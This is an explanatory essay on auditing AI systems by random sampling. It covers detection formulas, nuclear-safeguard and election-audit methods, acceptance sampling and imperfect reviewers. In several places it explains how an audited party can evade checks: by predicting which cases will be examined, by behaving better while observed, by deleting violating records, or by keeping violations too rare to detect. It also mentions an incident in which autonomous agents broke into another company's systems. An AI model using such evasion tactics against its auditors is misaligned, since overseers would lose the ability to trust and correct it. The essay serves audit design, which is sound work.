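# Auditing AI systems by sampling when the audited party may cheat

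## What it means to audit an AI system by sampling

In an audit by sampling, an auditor examines some of the cases to which a rule applies and draws a conclusion about all of them. Financial auditors have long worked this way, because nobody can read every invoice of a large company. The problem is larger with AI systems, since one system may make more decisions in a week than an inspection agency could review in a year. The auditor can use probability theory to calculate how far to trust the conclusion, but only under certain conditions, and a company or state with something to hide has reason to violate them.

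Suppose a provider runs an AI system that decides credit applications. Last year the system made 100,000 decisions, and 1,000 of them were unlawful. The auditor does not know how many were unlawful and has time to examine 300 decisions.

The 100,000 decisions form the population, whose size is N. Each decision is a case, and an unlawful decision is a violation. There are d = 1,000 violations, so the violation rate p = d/N is 1 percent. The sample size is n = 300, so the sampling fraction f = n/N is 0.3 percent. A sample is random if every possible set of 300 decisions has the same chance of being selected. A random sample will contain three violations on average and has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one.

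To draw a sample, the auditor needs a list of cases, which here is the provider's log of decisions. This list may omit part of the population. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), from the Irish regulator of accountants and auditors (IAASA), defines the population as the data from which the auditor selects the sample and about which the auditor wants to draw conclusions. Under that definition the list and the population are the same, but they can differ when the party under audit writes the list.

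The audited party is the body whose compliance the auditor checks. Here it is the provider, but elsewhere it might be a government. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) set out the usual classification of auditors. In a first-party audit a company examines its own products, in a second-party audit a contractual partner does so, and in a third-party audit an ostensibly independent body does. They warn that a third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

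### What auditors sample

Besides decisions about people, an auditor may sample a model's outputs, for instance by sending it test applications from two groups and comparing the answers. The auditor may also sample items of training data. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point to dataset audits that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content in widely used training sets.

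Other populations are physical or institutional. An inspector at a data centre could pick some of the AI chips on the owner's register and check that each is in its listed location. An auditor could also recompute a few stretches of a declared training run and compare the results with the developer's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a training compute figure as its example of a claim that an auditor might verify. A regulator may sample whole firms. Raji and colleagues found that many audit schemes cover every firm under a regulator's authority, while regulators with scarce resources tend to pick firms by risk or after complaints.

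A single violation matters much more in some of these populations than in others. An unlawful credit decision harms one applicant, while a single concealed training run may be exactly what a limit on training exists to prevent. Auditors therefore have to decide what they want to learn from a sample before drawing it.

### Three questions

The auditor may ask whether there is any violation at all. One unlawful decision in the sample is enough to show that there is. But violations may exist even if the sample contains none. In the credit case, about one random sample in twenty contains none of the 1,000 unlawful decisions. To establish that a population contains no violation, an auditor would have to examine every case with a check that never fails.

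To estimate how high the violation rate is, the auditor projects the sample onto the population. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company auditors, gives an example. An auditor examines every twentieth item of 1,000, finds overstatements totaling $3,000 in those 50 items, divides by the sampling fraction of one twentieth and gets a projected overstatement of $60,000. In the credit case, three violations among 300 decisions would project to 1,000 among 100,000, which is the true number, but chance will often move the estimate. About nine random samples in ten would contain between one and six violations, giving projections from roughly 330 to 2,000.

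Often the auditor only needs to know whether the rate is below a limit, which financial auditors call the tolerable rate. The PCAOB suggests 5 percent or less where the auditor means to rely heavily on the sample, and 10 percent or more where other tests will support it. Checking a rate against a limit calls for more caution than estimating it, because a sample may by chance contain unusually few violations. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes certifying an AI deployment only if an upper bound on its failure rate, computed from the sample, does not exceed the limit. With three violations in 300 and 95 percent confidence, that bound is about 2.6 percent. The provider in the credit case would therefore pass under a limit of 3 percent but fail under a limit of 2 percent, although its true rate is 1 percent.

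deVadoss wants regulators to treat compliance in general as a rate of this kind, which holds for a stated mix of uses and expires after a stated time. For systems that will always make some errors this is realistic. It also has a price, since a limit of 3 percent tolerates nearly 3,000 unlawful decisions in the credit case, and each of those applicants still has a grievance.

### Why the selection has to be random

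A random draw gives every credit decision the same 0.3 percent chance of selection, whatever its date, content or applicant. The share of unlawful decisions in the sample therefore matches their share in the population, apart from chance error, and the auditor can calculate how large that error is likely to be. This is why IAASA reserves the term "statistical sampling" for methods that combine random selection with probability theory. The accountancy body ACCA, in *Audit sampling*, classes random selection and systematic selection (taking every twentieth item, for example) as statistical. It excludes haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a method, and block selection, in which the auditor takes a run of neighbouring items.

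Suppose an auditor samples the first 300 decisions of January because they are convenient to collect, but all the unlawful decisions were made after a software update in June. The sample will contain no violations, and neither would a sample of 3,000 decisions from January. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't correct for sampling from the wrong period.

Samples that the audited party volunteers are worse, because the party may know where the violations are. The hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit and controlled its scope. According to Raji and colleagues, the auditors reviewed the documentation of just one of the company's assessments of job candidates and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Raji and colleagues also cite a study that found that audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations, in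 part because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

Complaints do carry information. In one analysis that Raji and colleagues cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes would fare at later inspections. But some groups complain less than others about the same problem, so an auditor who follows complaints will look less often at the problems those groups face. It makes sense to use complaints and other warning signs to find violations, and a separate random sample to measure their rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a mixture of this kind for checking whether people still understand research that AI systems produce. Auditors would choose some contributions for their importance or risk, and others at random or by organisational unit so that they can track trends.

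Both accounting regulators accept samples based on the auditor's judgement. Such a sample may well lead to the right conclusion, but the auditor has no numerical estimate of the chance of a wrong one.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The 95 percent in the credit case, like every guarantee of its kind, rests on four assumptions:

- The sampling list is complete.
- The audited party cannot predict the selection.
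- Checking a case does not change it.
- The check works.

Completeness comes first because no sample from a list can reveal what the list omits. The PCAOB's remedy is to sample from another source where the missing items would appear. For example, an auditor who suspects unrecorded sales samples shipping documents instead of the sales ledger. IAASA also expects auditors to obtain evidence that the population they sample is complete. For credit decisions, the second source might be the letters that applicants received.

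Unpredictability matters because a party that knows which 300 decisions the auditor will read can take care over those and neglect the rest. To prevent this, deVadoss proposes that, before the first decision arrives, the auditor randomly choose which decisions to examine and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of that choice. The fingerprint hides the choice and prevents the auditor from changing it later. The auditor discloses the selection once the outcomes exist. In theory, the system then cannot treat the audited decisions differently, provided that judging outcomes leaves no trace the system could observe when it decides. deVadoss adds that someone independent of the provider must do the judging. The supporting studies use only synthetic data, so the procedure has not yet been tested on a real provider.

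A working system or organisation may change its behaviour while an auditor is observing it, whereas reading an honest log doesn't change the past decisions it records. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 hospitals in England in which patients perceived the wards as cleaner during inspection periods. An auditor who sampled only those periods would have learned how clean the wards were during inspections, but not at other times.

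The last assumption concerns sensitivity, the chance that checking a violating case reveals the violation. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), a mathematical treatment of when to review an AI system's decisions, assumes that the auditor corrects every error in a decision under review. But the PCAOB notes that auditors may fail to recognise a misstatement in a document they examine, and that examining every item would not prevent this. If the credit auditor recognises only 70 percent of unlawful decisions, the estimated rate will settle near 0.7 percent instead of 1 percent, however large the sample. Some cases cannot be checked at all, for instance because the file is gone. Under IAASA's rule, the auditor counts such a case as a deviation if no suitable alternative check exists, which removes the most obvious incentive to lose files.

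An honest party can break any of these assumptions by accident. A server fault deletes part of a log, staff work more carefully when a visitor is in the building, or an auditor misreads a form. A dishonest party can do the same things on purpose, and the effect is far larger because it can choose which decisions are affected. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions are unlawful, and 1,000 decisions are missing from the provider's log. If a random fault removed them, only about ten of the missing decisions were unlawful, and the sample is nearly as good as before. If the provider removed them deliberately, all 1,000 unlawful decisions may be gone, and an auditor who read all 99,000 remaining entries would find no violations.

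An audited party can deliberately evade a check in three main ways. It may predict the check and comply only when and where it expects the auditor to look. It may recognise a check in progress and behave better or answer differently until it ends. Or it may keep cases out of the check by omitting them from the list the auditor samples from, or by altering their records before the auditor sees them.

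### Black-box and fuller access

How well an auditor can guard against evasion depends partly on access. The credit auditor reads records of real decisions. Many auditors of AI systems have had only what Casper and colleagues call black-box access, which lets them send inputs to the system and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set in training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes to reach an answer). Casper and colleagues also distinguish outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

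Casper and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on black-box access alone. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they guess which ones matter and miss rare failures. They also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Finally, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

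That last point is correct, but it does not rule out sampling. Random selection from a complete list of real decisions supplies the additional assumptions needed to draw a conclusion about the rate of violations on that list, though not about inputs that nobody has sent yet. An auditor who writes test questions can conclude even less, because the answers are a sample only of what the auditor thought to ask.

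More recent experiments suggest that the value of access to a model's internals depends on the question, and that outputs may be nearly enough for a question about a rate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to audit other models. One task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups, a gap that can run from 0 to 1. When the auditing network was large enough, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

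The result reversed when the task was to detect false answers, meaning responses that the model had given to a different input. Given only yes-or-no outputs, the auditing network did no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. It improved as Goyal and colleagues revealed more of the model's internals. The experiments used small classifiers with five input features, and Goyal and colleagues had chosen the false answers to look plausible, so the figures may not apply to large commercial systems. The underlying problem probably does apply to them, because a yes or no alone doesn't show which input produced it.

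Auditors still mostly have to negotiate for fuller access. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant it through individual contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment. Goyal and colleagues describe a recent example. After autonomous agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

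Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The researchers consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and the lowest level the best that current practice achieves.

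## Sampling fraction, sample size and the chance of finding a violation

If the sampling list is complete, the draw is random and the check never fails, the chance of finding a violation depends on the population size N, the number of violations d and the sample size n. Lawmakers have often fixed the sampling fraction f = n/N, but 1 percent of a large population is as good a check as 1 percent of a small one only if the number of violations is the same in both. If the number of violations grows in proportion to the population, the auditor needs roughly the same number of cases whatever the population's size.

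### The detection formula

Write C(N, n) for the number of different samples of n cases that an auditor can draw from N. A sample without any violation consists entirely of compliant cases, of which there are N − d, so C(N − d, n) of the equally likely samples miss every violation. The detection probability, meaning the chance that the sample contains at least one violation, is therefore

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n).

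Multiplying the probabilities one draw at a time gives the same answer. *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing* (McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues, 2007) uses the example of an election with 500 precincts (the local units that report vote totals), of which 100 have miscounts. An auditor who recounts 20 precincts finds none of the miscounts with probability 400/500 × 399/499 × … × 381/481, or about 1 percent. The fractions fall slightly because each correctly counted precinct that the auditor draws leaves the pool.

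When the sample is a small part of the population, the auditor can ignore this shrinking of the pool. Each draw then misses with probability 1 − p, where p is the violation rate, and the detection probability is approximately

1 − (1 − p)^n.

This approximation no longer includes the population size. It understates the chance of finding a violation, since removing good cases from the pool can only make the next draw more likely to hit a bad one.

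It is also possible to follow the violations instead of the draws. Each violation has a chance of 1 − f of staying out of the sample. If violations are few compared with the population, their escapes are nearly independent, and the detection probability is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^d.

Now the sample size and the population size matter only through their ratio. When n and d are both small next to N, the two approximations nearly agree, and both are close to 1 − e^(−nd/N), where nd/N is the expected number of violations in the sample. If that number is three, the detection probability is about 95 percent, which is where the figure in the credit case came from.

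The exact formula is worth using for small populations. In *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits For Reliability*, Darby checked two techniques that Sandia National Laboratories used to decide how many nuclear weapons to test from a shrinking stockpile. One technique gave samples that were too small, an error that mattered only when the stockpile was small.

### When a percentage matters and when a number does

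Suppose an auditor always checks 1 percent of cases, and 1 percent of cases are violations. In a population of 1,000 the auditor checks 10 cases and finds a violation about 9.6 percent of the time. In a population of 100,000 the auditor checks 1,000 cases and almost always finds one. If each population has exactly 10 violations, the chance of finding one is about 9.6 percent in both.

To find how many cases a fixed rate requires, set the chance of missing equal to the largest acceptable value and solve for n. For a 1 percent rate and a 5 percent chance of missing, the condition is 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07. The auditor needs 299 cases, and that number is enough for a population of any size. The exact formula gives slightly smaller samples, and much smaller ones only when the population itself is small:

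| Population | Sample for 95 percent detection if 1 percent of cases are violations | Sample for 95 percent detection if exactly 10 cases are violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 258 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 25,886 |

An auditor of credit decisions usually cares about the rate of violations, and so should think about the number of cases sampled. An inspector looking for ten diverted chips in a data centre that holds 100,000 cares about the count of violations, and has to check more than a quarter of the chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If there is only one violation, such as one concealed training run among many declared ones, the chance of finding it is exactly the sampling fraction f, so an inspector who wants a 95 percent chance has to check 95 percent of the population.

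### The nuclear inspectors' formula

None of this helps an auditor who has no value for d, which is what the auditor is trying to learn about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, avoids this problem by asking how many violations would cause serious harm.

The IAEA's agreements with states call for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and for deterrence through the risk of detection. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the agreements left these terms undefined and that an advisory group of technical experts spent several years considering how to quantify them. A significant quantity is roughly enough material to make a bomb possible.

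In its statistical manual for safeguards, the IAEA (1982) starts from such a goal amount, M. If every container in a store holds an amount x, a thief who wants to tamper with as few containers as possible will empty M/x of them, so d = M/x. The inspectors choose β, the chance of missing the theft that they are prepared to accept. Setting (1 − n/N)^d equal to β and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

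The manual gives the example of a plant where one store has 12,000 containers of 20 kg of uranium each. The goal amount is 1,500 kg, so d is 75, and with β at 5 percent the inspectors must check 470 containers. Another store at the plant has 47,760 containers of 5 kg each, so d is 300 and the sample is 475. The samples are almost the same size, even though the sampling fraction is 3.9 percent in the first store and 1.0 percent in the second. This is because the stores hold nearly the same total amount of uranium, so a theft of 1,500 kg means a violation rate of about 0.63 percent in either.

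The formula is a good approximation. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that an exact calculation saves at most three samples in all cases relevant to safeguards. The IAEA also keeps samples small by counting a single defective container as detection. A plan with a higher acceptance number, which lets the state pass with one or two defects in the sample, needs more checks for the same protection.

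The manual proves that a thief gains little by taking some from each store if inspectors use the formula in every store. Taking only a share of M from a store raises the chance of escaping detection there, but the thief has to escape detection in every store, and the product of the separate chances is about β. For three ways of spreading a theft of 1,500 kg over the plant's seven stores, the manual calculates chances of escape between 4.3 and 4.9 percent.

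That proof covers thefts large enough for the inspectors' instruments to detect. A thief could instead take a small amount from each of many containers, which raises d but makes each violation harder to recognise. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agency deals with this. Inspectors flag a container when its measured content is more than three standard deviations below the declared content. Analysts then combine the chance of selecting tampered containers with the chance of recognising them, repeat the calculation for many values of d, and report the lowest detection probability they find.

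Bevill and colleagues also apply the method to an enrichment plant with invented but realistic figures. The thief's best plan is to take about four fifths of a significant quantity from the enriched uranium and the rest from the depleted uranium, and the detection probability is then only 11.2 percent. The enriched share is almost all the material in one cylinder. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so their chance of catching that part of the theft equals the sampling fraction, 8.8 percent. The example illustrates how weak a sample of ordinary size is when a cheater needs only one or two violations, though it is not evidence about real inspections.

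The credit auditor can allow for imperfect checks in the same way. If the auditor recognises only 70 percent of unlawful decisions, the chance that a random decision reveals a violation is 0.7p instead of p. A sample of 300 then has an 88 percent chance of finding a violation instead of 95 percent, and the auditor needs 427 decisions to get back to 95 percent.

The formula also assumes that every item holds the same amount of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary, so that the number of items a thief needs varies too. N includes only the items that a state has declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that an earlier inspection system built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

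### The dispute over election recounts

Several US states check their voting machines by recounting paper ballots by hand in a fixed percentage of precincts. California has traditionally used 1 percent, and in 2007 Connecticut adopted 10 percent for many elections. The MIT Election Lab (2023) found almost no research on such audits, and no sign that states had based their rules on rigorously defended criteria.

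McCarthy and colleagues argued against percentages in 2007, when Congress was considering bills of this kind, and they made the case to statisticians in *Percentage-Based versus Statistical-Power-Based Vote Tabulation Audits* (2008). Like the IAEA, they derive d from the harm that matters, here the wrong candidate winning. They assume that a shift of more than 20 percentage points in any one precinct would look suspicious enough to trigger a recount by itself. To overturn a margin of 6 points, someone has to shift 3 percent of all votes from one candidate to the other, and at 20 points per precinct this takes precincts with 15 percent of the votes. Fewer bad precincts are enough to overturn a narrower margin, so finding one takes a larger sample.

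Under these assumptions, a 1 percent recount is much more likely to detect an outcome-changing miscount in a large contest than in a small one. With a margin of 1 point, miscounts in 2.5 percent of precincts could change the winner. A statewide race in California has about 22,000 precincts, so officials would recount 220 of them and would detect such a miscount more than 99 percent of the time. In a congressional district with 500 precincts, they would recount five and detect it about 12 percent of the time.

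Raising the percentage does not solve the problem. McCarthy and colleagues calculate that in a 500-precinct district with a margin of 0.9 points, even a 10 percent recount has only about a 72 percent chance of detecting a miscount that changed the winner. That figure is for precincts of average size. In Ohio's fifth congressional district in 2004, the largest 55 of the 640 precincts held 15 percent of the votes, so someone who tampered only with large precincts would have needed far fewer of them. In this worst case, the chance of detection falls from 72 percent to about 41 percent, and officials would have to recount almost 300 of the 500 precincts to raise it to 99 percent. By contrast, in a statewide California race with a 5-point margin, a 3 percent recount would cover more than nine times as many precincts as necessary.

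Some of the proposed laws tied the percentage of precincts audited to the reported margin, for example 10 percent for margins below 1 point, 5 percent for margins from 1 to 2 points and 3 percent above that. McCarthy and colleagues point out that a cheat could exploit these thresholds by adding a few votes to push the reported margin from just under 1 point to exactly 1 point. This halves the sample, and in a 500-precinct district it lowers the chance of detection from about 75 percent to less than 50 percent.

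The risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark proposed, has since gained ground as an alternative. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (2018) reports that Colorado and other states were beginning to use it. Stark and Mark Lindeman, one of McCarthy's co-authors, explained the method for a wider readership in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012). Officials first set a risk limit, the largest chance they will accept of confirming a wrong winner. They then compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result, and stop once the two agree too closely for the reported winner to have plausibly lost. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand.

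The detection formula gives approximate sample sizes for an election audit in which officials can compare each sampled ballot with the machine's own record of it. One misread ballot changes the margin by at most two votes, so a false margin of 5 percent requires errors on at least 2.5 percent of ballots. If the outcome is wrong, the chance that 119 random ballots all match is below 5 percent. For a margin of 0.9 percent, the sample must be 665 ballots. Neither figure depends on how many people voted. The audit works only if the paper ballots are a trustworthy record, because comparing an outcome with falsified paper can't correct it.

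McCarthy and colleagues are clearly right about detecting a wrong outcome, but fixed percentages still have practical advantages. Anyone can check whether a county recounted one precinct in a hundred, whereas a sample size based on detection probability depends on inputs that a reluctant party can dispute. An AI provider that persuades its regulator to test for a violation rate of 3 percent instead of 1 percent cuts the required sample from 299 cases to 99. A percentage set by statute leaves less room for such bargaining. A minimum share in every district also helps with local faults, and McCarthy and colleagues would recount at least one precinct in each county where an audited race is on the ballot.

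It therefore seems sensible for a rule on AI audits to set both a detection target and a minimum percentage. With a target of 95 percent detection at a 1 percent violation rate and a minimum of 1 percent of cases, the target would determine the sample size for populations up to about 30,000, and the minimum would determine it for larger ones. Risk-limiting audits would be harder for regulators to adapt, because election officials can fall back on a full hand count, whereas nobody is likely to read all 100,000 credit decisions.

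### What a clean sample proves

When the credit auditor examines 300 decisions and finds no violations, the auditor can calculate an upper bound on the violation rate. If the rate is p, a sample of n decisions is clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability is at least 5 percent for rates up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because −ln 0.05 is about 3. For 300 clean decisions, this approximation, known as the rule of three, gives an upper bound of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

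In a population of 100,000, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with about 1,000 unlawful decisions. The bound is inversely proportional to the sample size, so an auditor who wants to limit the possible number to about 100 has to find no violations in a sample of 3,000. If the auditor recognises only 70 percent of violations, the bound for 300 decisions rises to 3/(0.7 × 300), or about 1.4 percent.

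The detection probability is the chance that a sample reveals at least one violation if a stated number of violations exists. The chance that a provider complies, given a clean sample, also depends on how common violations were to begin with. A clean sample with a 95 percent detection probability therefore does not imply that the provider is 95 percent likely to comply.

Suppose an auditor examines 299 decisions from each of 1,000 providers, and each provider either complies fully or breaks the rule in 1 percent of its decisions. If 100 of the providers are violators, about 5 of them pass, along with all 900 honest ones, so a provider that passes has only about a 0.5 percent chance of being a violator. If 900 are violators, about 45 of them pass, along with the 100 honest ones, and about 31 percent of the providers that pass are violators. The audit catches about 95 percent of violators in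 both cases, but the chance that a passing provider is a violator also depends on how common violators were to begin with. Bayesian reasoning combines a prior estimate of this kind with the evidence of a sample, and *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* develops it for elections as an alternative to risk-limiting audits.

A provider that breaks the rule in 0.1 percent of its decisions, rather than 1 percent, has about a 74 percent chance of passing an audit of 299 decisions, so a clean result is weak evidence against violations that rare. A provider that knows the sample size can calculate this and may keep its violations rare enough to pass. Even then the audit has reduced the harm, because 100 applicants out of 100,000 have suffered an unlawful decision instead of 1,000.

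## Choosing a sampling plan

About a quarter of the providers that break the rule in only 0.1 percent of their decisions will also fail the audit of 299 decisions. A regulator may accept that, but if it considers 0.1 percent tolerable and 1 percent unacceptable, the auditor needs a plan that separates the two rates more reliably. Factory inspectors worked out how to design such plans in the 1920s.

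### Acceptance sampling

*A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) uses probability theory to decide whether a buyer should accept a batch of goods from a producer. The inspector draws a random sample of n items and accepts the batch if the number of defective items in the sample is no more than the acceptance number c. The 299-decision audit is such a plan with c = 0.

The method spread during the Second World War, when the United States needed to assure the quality of war material (*The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System*, 1982). Vandenbemden (2026) traces today's international standard for such inspections to the American military standard.

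When the sample is a small part of the population, the chance that a party with violation rate p passes is the sum, for k from 0 to c, of

C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k).

Each term is the chance of finding exactly k violations. A graph of this sum against p is the plan's operating characteristic curve. In NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the example is a sample of 52 with an acceptance number of 3:

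| True violation rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99.8 percent |
| 3 percent | 93.0 percent |
| 5 percent | 73.9 percent |
| 7 percent | 50.2 percent |
| 10 percent | 22.3 percent |
| 12 percent | 11.5 percent |

An ideal curve would stay at 100 percent up to the legal limit and then drop to zero, but only an error-free check of every case can achieve that. If the limit is 5 percent, a provider with a rate of 3 percent complies but still fails 7 percent of the time under this plan, while a provider with a rate of 10 percent passes 22 percent of the time. Inspectors call the chance of failing an acceptable batch the producer's risk, and the chance of passing an unacceptable one the consumer's risk. With a fixed sample size, raising the acceptance number lowers the producer's risk but raises the consumer's risk. The inspector needs a larger sample to lower both.

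An example from Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, shows how much larger the sample must be if the inspector allows some defects. A buyer wants at most a 10 percent chance of accepting a batch of 1,000 items if 3 percent of them are defective. The factory's normal output is 0.45 percent defective. If the inspector takes 75 items and allows no defects, 28.7 percent of normal batches fail. If the inspector takes 170 items and allows two, only 4.2 percent fail, and the buyer has the same protection.

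The same calculation gives the following plans for the credit audit. Under each plan, a provider with a 1 percent violation rate has a 5 percent chance of passing.

| Sample size | Acceptance number | Chance that a provider with a 0.1 percent rate fails |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 26 percent |
| 473 | 1 | 8 percent |
| 628 | 2 | 3 percent |
| 773 | 3 | 1 percent |

In this example, a plan that tolerates three violations is exactly as strict towards the provider with a 1 percent violation rate as a plan that tolerates none. It requires more than twice as many checks and mainly benefits providers with few violations. The regulator can still order a provider that passes to fix the violations the auditor found.

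In Dodge and Romig's scheme, when a batch fails, someone inspects all the remaining items and replaces the defective ones. Most audits of AI systems have no such step. It limits the average share of defective items among those the buyer receives, however bad the factory's output is. For batches of 10,000 and the plan that samples 52 items, NIST puts the worst average at about 3.7 percent, which occurs when 6 percent of the factory's output is defective. If the output is worse than that, most batches fail and have their defective items replaced. Poor quality also makes inspection more expensive. The average number of items inspected per batch rises from 753 when 3 percent are defective to 7,779 when 10 percent are. Dodge and Romig report that the threat of this cost made producers control quality during manufacture.

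Dodge and Romig did not consider sampling suitable where a characteristic is vital to the product and full inspection is feasible. A declared list of a few dozen large training runs would probably be such a case.

The current standard for routine inspection, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), covers records and administrative procedures as well as goods, so an auditor could apply it to monthly batches of credit decisions. It requires stricter inspection when quality falls and allows the auditor to take smaller samples or skip some batches when quality stays high. This suits an honest producer, but a provider that intends to cheat can behave well until it qualifies for light inspection and then violate the requirement being audited.

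The standard also assumes a continuing series of batches from one producer and one production process, but an AI provider changes its process whenever it updates the model. The companion standard on isolated batches suits a single audit better. According to BSI's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, the companion standard's plans usually keep the consumer's risk below 10 percent at a stated limit.

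### Checking risky cases more often

An auditor often has some idea where violations are likely, for example among applicants with no credit history, and can give those cases a higher chance of selection. Suppose a population of 100,000 decisions contains 100 violations, all among 2,000 high-risk cases. A plain random sample of 300 includes about six high-risk cases and finds a violation about 26 percent of the time. If the auditor instead draws 100 of the 300 cases at random from the high-risk group, the chance of finding at least one violation rises to about 99 percent.

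A stratum is a part of the population that the auditor samples separately. When quality may differ between parts of a batch, Dodge and Romig advised inspectors to sample each part in proportion to its size. Here that would mean exactly six checks among the high-risk cases, and the detection probability would still be about 26 percent. Proportional sampling keeps the auditor from leaving out a stratum by chance, but detection improves much more when the auditor samples the high-risk stratum at a far higher rate than the rest.

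The violation rate in the sample is no longer an estimate of the overall rate. On average, 5 of the 100 high-risk checks reveal a violation and none of the other 200 do, which gives a rate of 5 in 300, or 1.7 percent. The true rate is 0.1 percent. To correct this, the auditor weights each checked case by the number of cases it represents. Each high-risk check represents 2,000/100 = 20 cases, and each of the others represents 98,000/200 = 490. The five violations therefore give an estimate of 5 × 20 = 100 violations among 100,000 decisions, which is the true number.

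*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general form of the same correction. It weights each case by how common its type is in the population, divided by how often the auditor selects that type, and the selection rule may change during the audit. Every type must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for types the auditor never checks. If the auditor knows the population's make-up only roughly, the method still works as long as the auditor can bound the error, but it needs more data.

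Large weights also make the estimate less stable. If a single violation happens to turn up among the 200 ordinary checks, it adds 490 to the projected total. An auditor who mainly wants to know the overall rate should therefore be careful about moving too many checks into a small stratum.

Some checks should stay purely random, since the auditor may be wrong about where the risk lies. If all 100 violations were among the 98,000 ordinary cases, the 200 checks there would find at least one about 18 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the plain sample. That loss is modest compared with the gain in the other scenario. If the auditor had moved all 300 checks into the high-risk stratum, the audit would find none of these violations. A provider that knows the auditor's weights may also shift its violations to wherever checks are rare. And if the provider labels which cases are high-risk,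 it can mislabel them, so the auditor should define the strata from information that the provider can't easily change.

### Allowing for checks that miss violations

Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect. With sensitivity s, the detection probability is about

1 − (1 − sp)^n.

The earlier calculation for the credit audit assumed that reviewers recognise 70 percent of the unlawful decisions they read (s = 0.7). If they recognise only half, the detection probability for 300 cases falls to 78 percent, and the auditor needs 598 cases to get back to 95 percent. When violations are rare, halving the sensitivity doubles the required sample.

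To estimate s, the auditor can have more careful reviewers check some cases a second time. This second sample has to include cases that the first reviewers passed, because any missed violations are among them. Suppose the first reviewers read 2,000 decisions and correctly flag 20 as unlawful. Experts then re-read a random 500 of the 1,980 decisions that the first reviewers passed, and find 5 more violations. At that rate, the 1,980 decisions contain about 20 missed violations, so the first reviewers caught about 20 of 40, and s is about 0.5. Similarly, state auditors re-reviewed New York City's checks on hiring software and found problems that the first review had missed.

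The estimate rests on only five violations, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 30 to 76 percent. The estimate is also too high if the experts overlook the same difficult violations as the first reviewers did. An auditor can get a better estimate by mixing known violations into the reviewers' pile without telling them. If the reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted cases, the sensitivity is probably between 36 and 64 percent, as long as the planted cases are as hard to recognise as real ones.

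Reviewers may also flag lawful decisions. If they flag 1 percent of them and the acceptance number is zero, a fully compliant provider fails the 300-case audit about 95 percent of the time. The simplest remedy is to have a second reviewer confirm every flagged case before it counts. This adds little work because few cases are flagged.

### Discounting near-identical cases

The formulas also assume that each new case brings new information. An auditor who sends an AI model 1,000 rewordings of the same request learns little after the first few, since a model that handles one properly will probably handle the rest properly. The same holds for credit decisions from one branch or one version of the software.

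Survey statisticians measure this loss by the design effect. If the cases come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same group, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)r.

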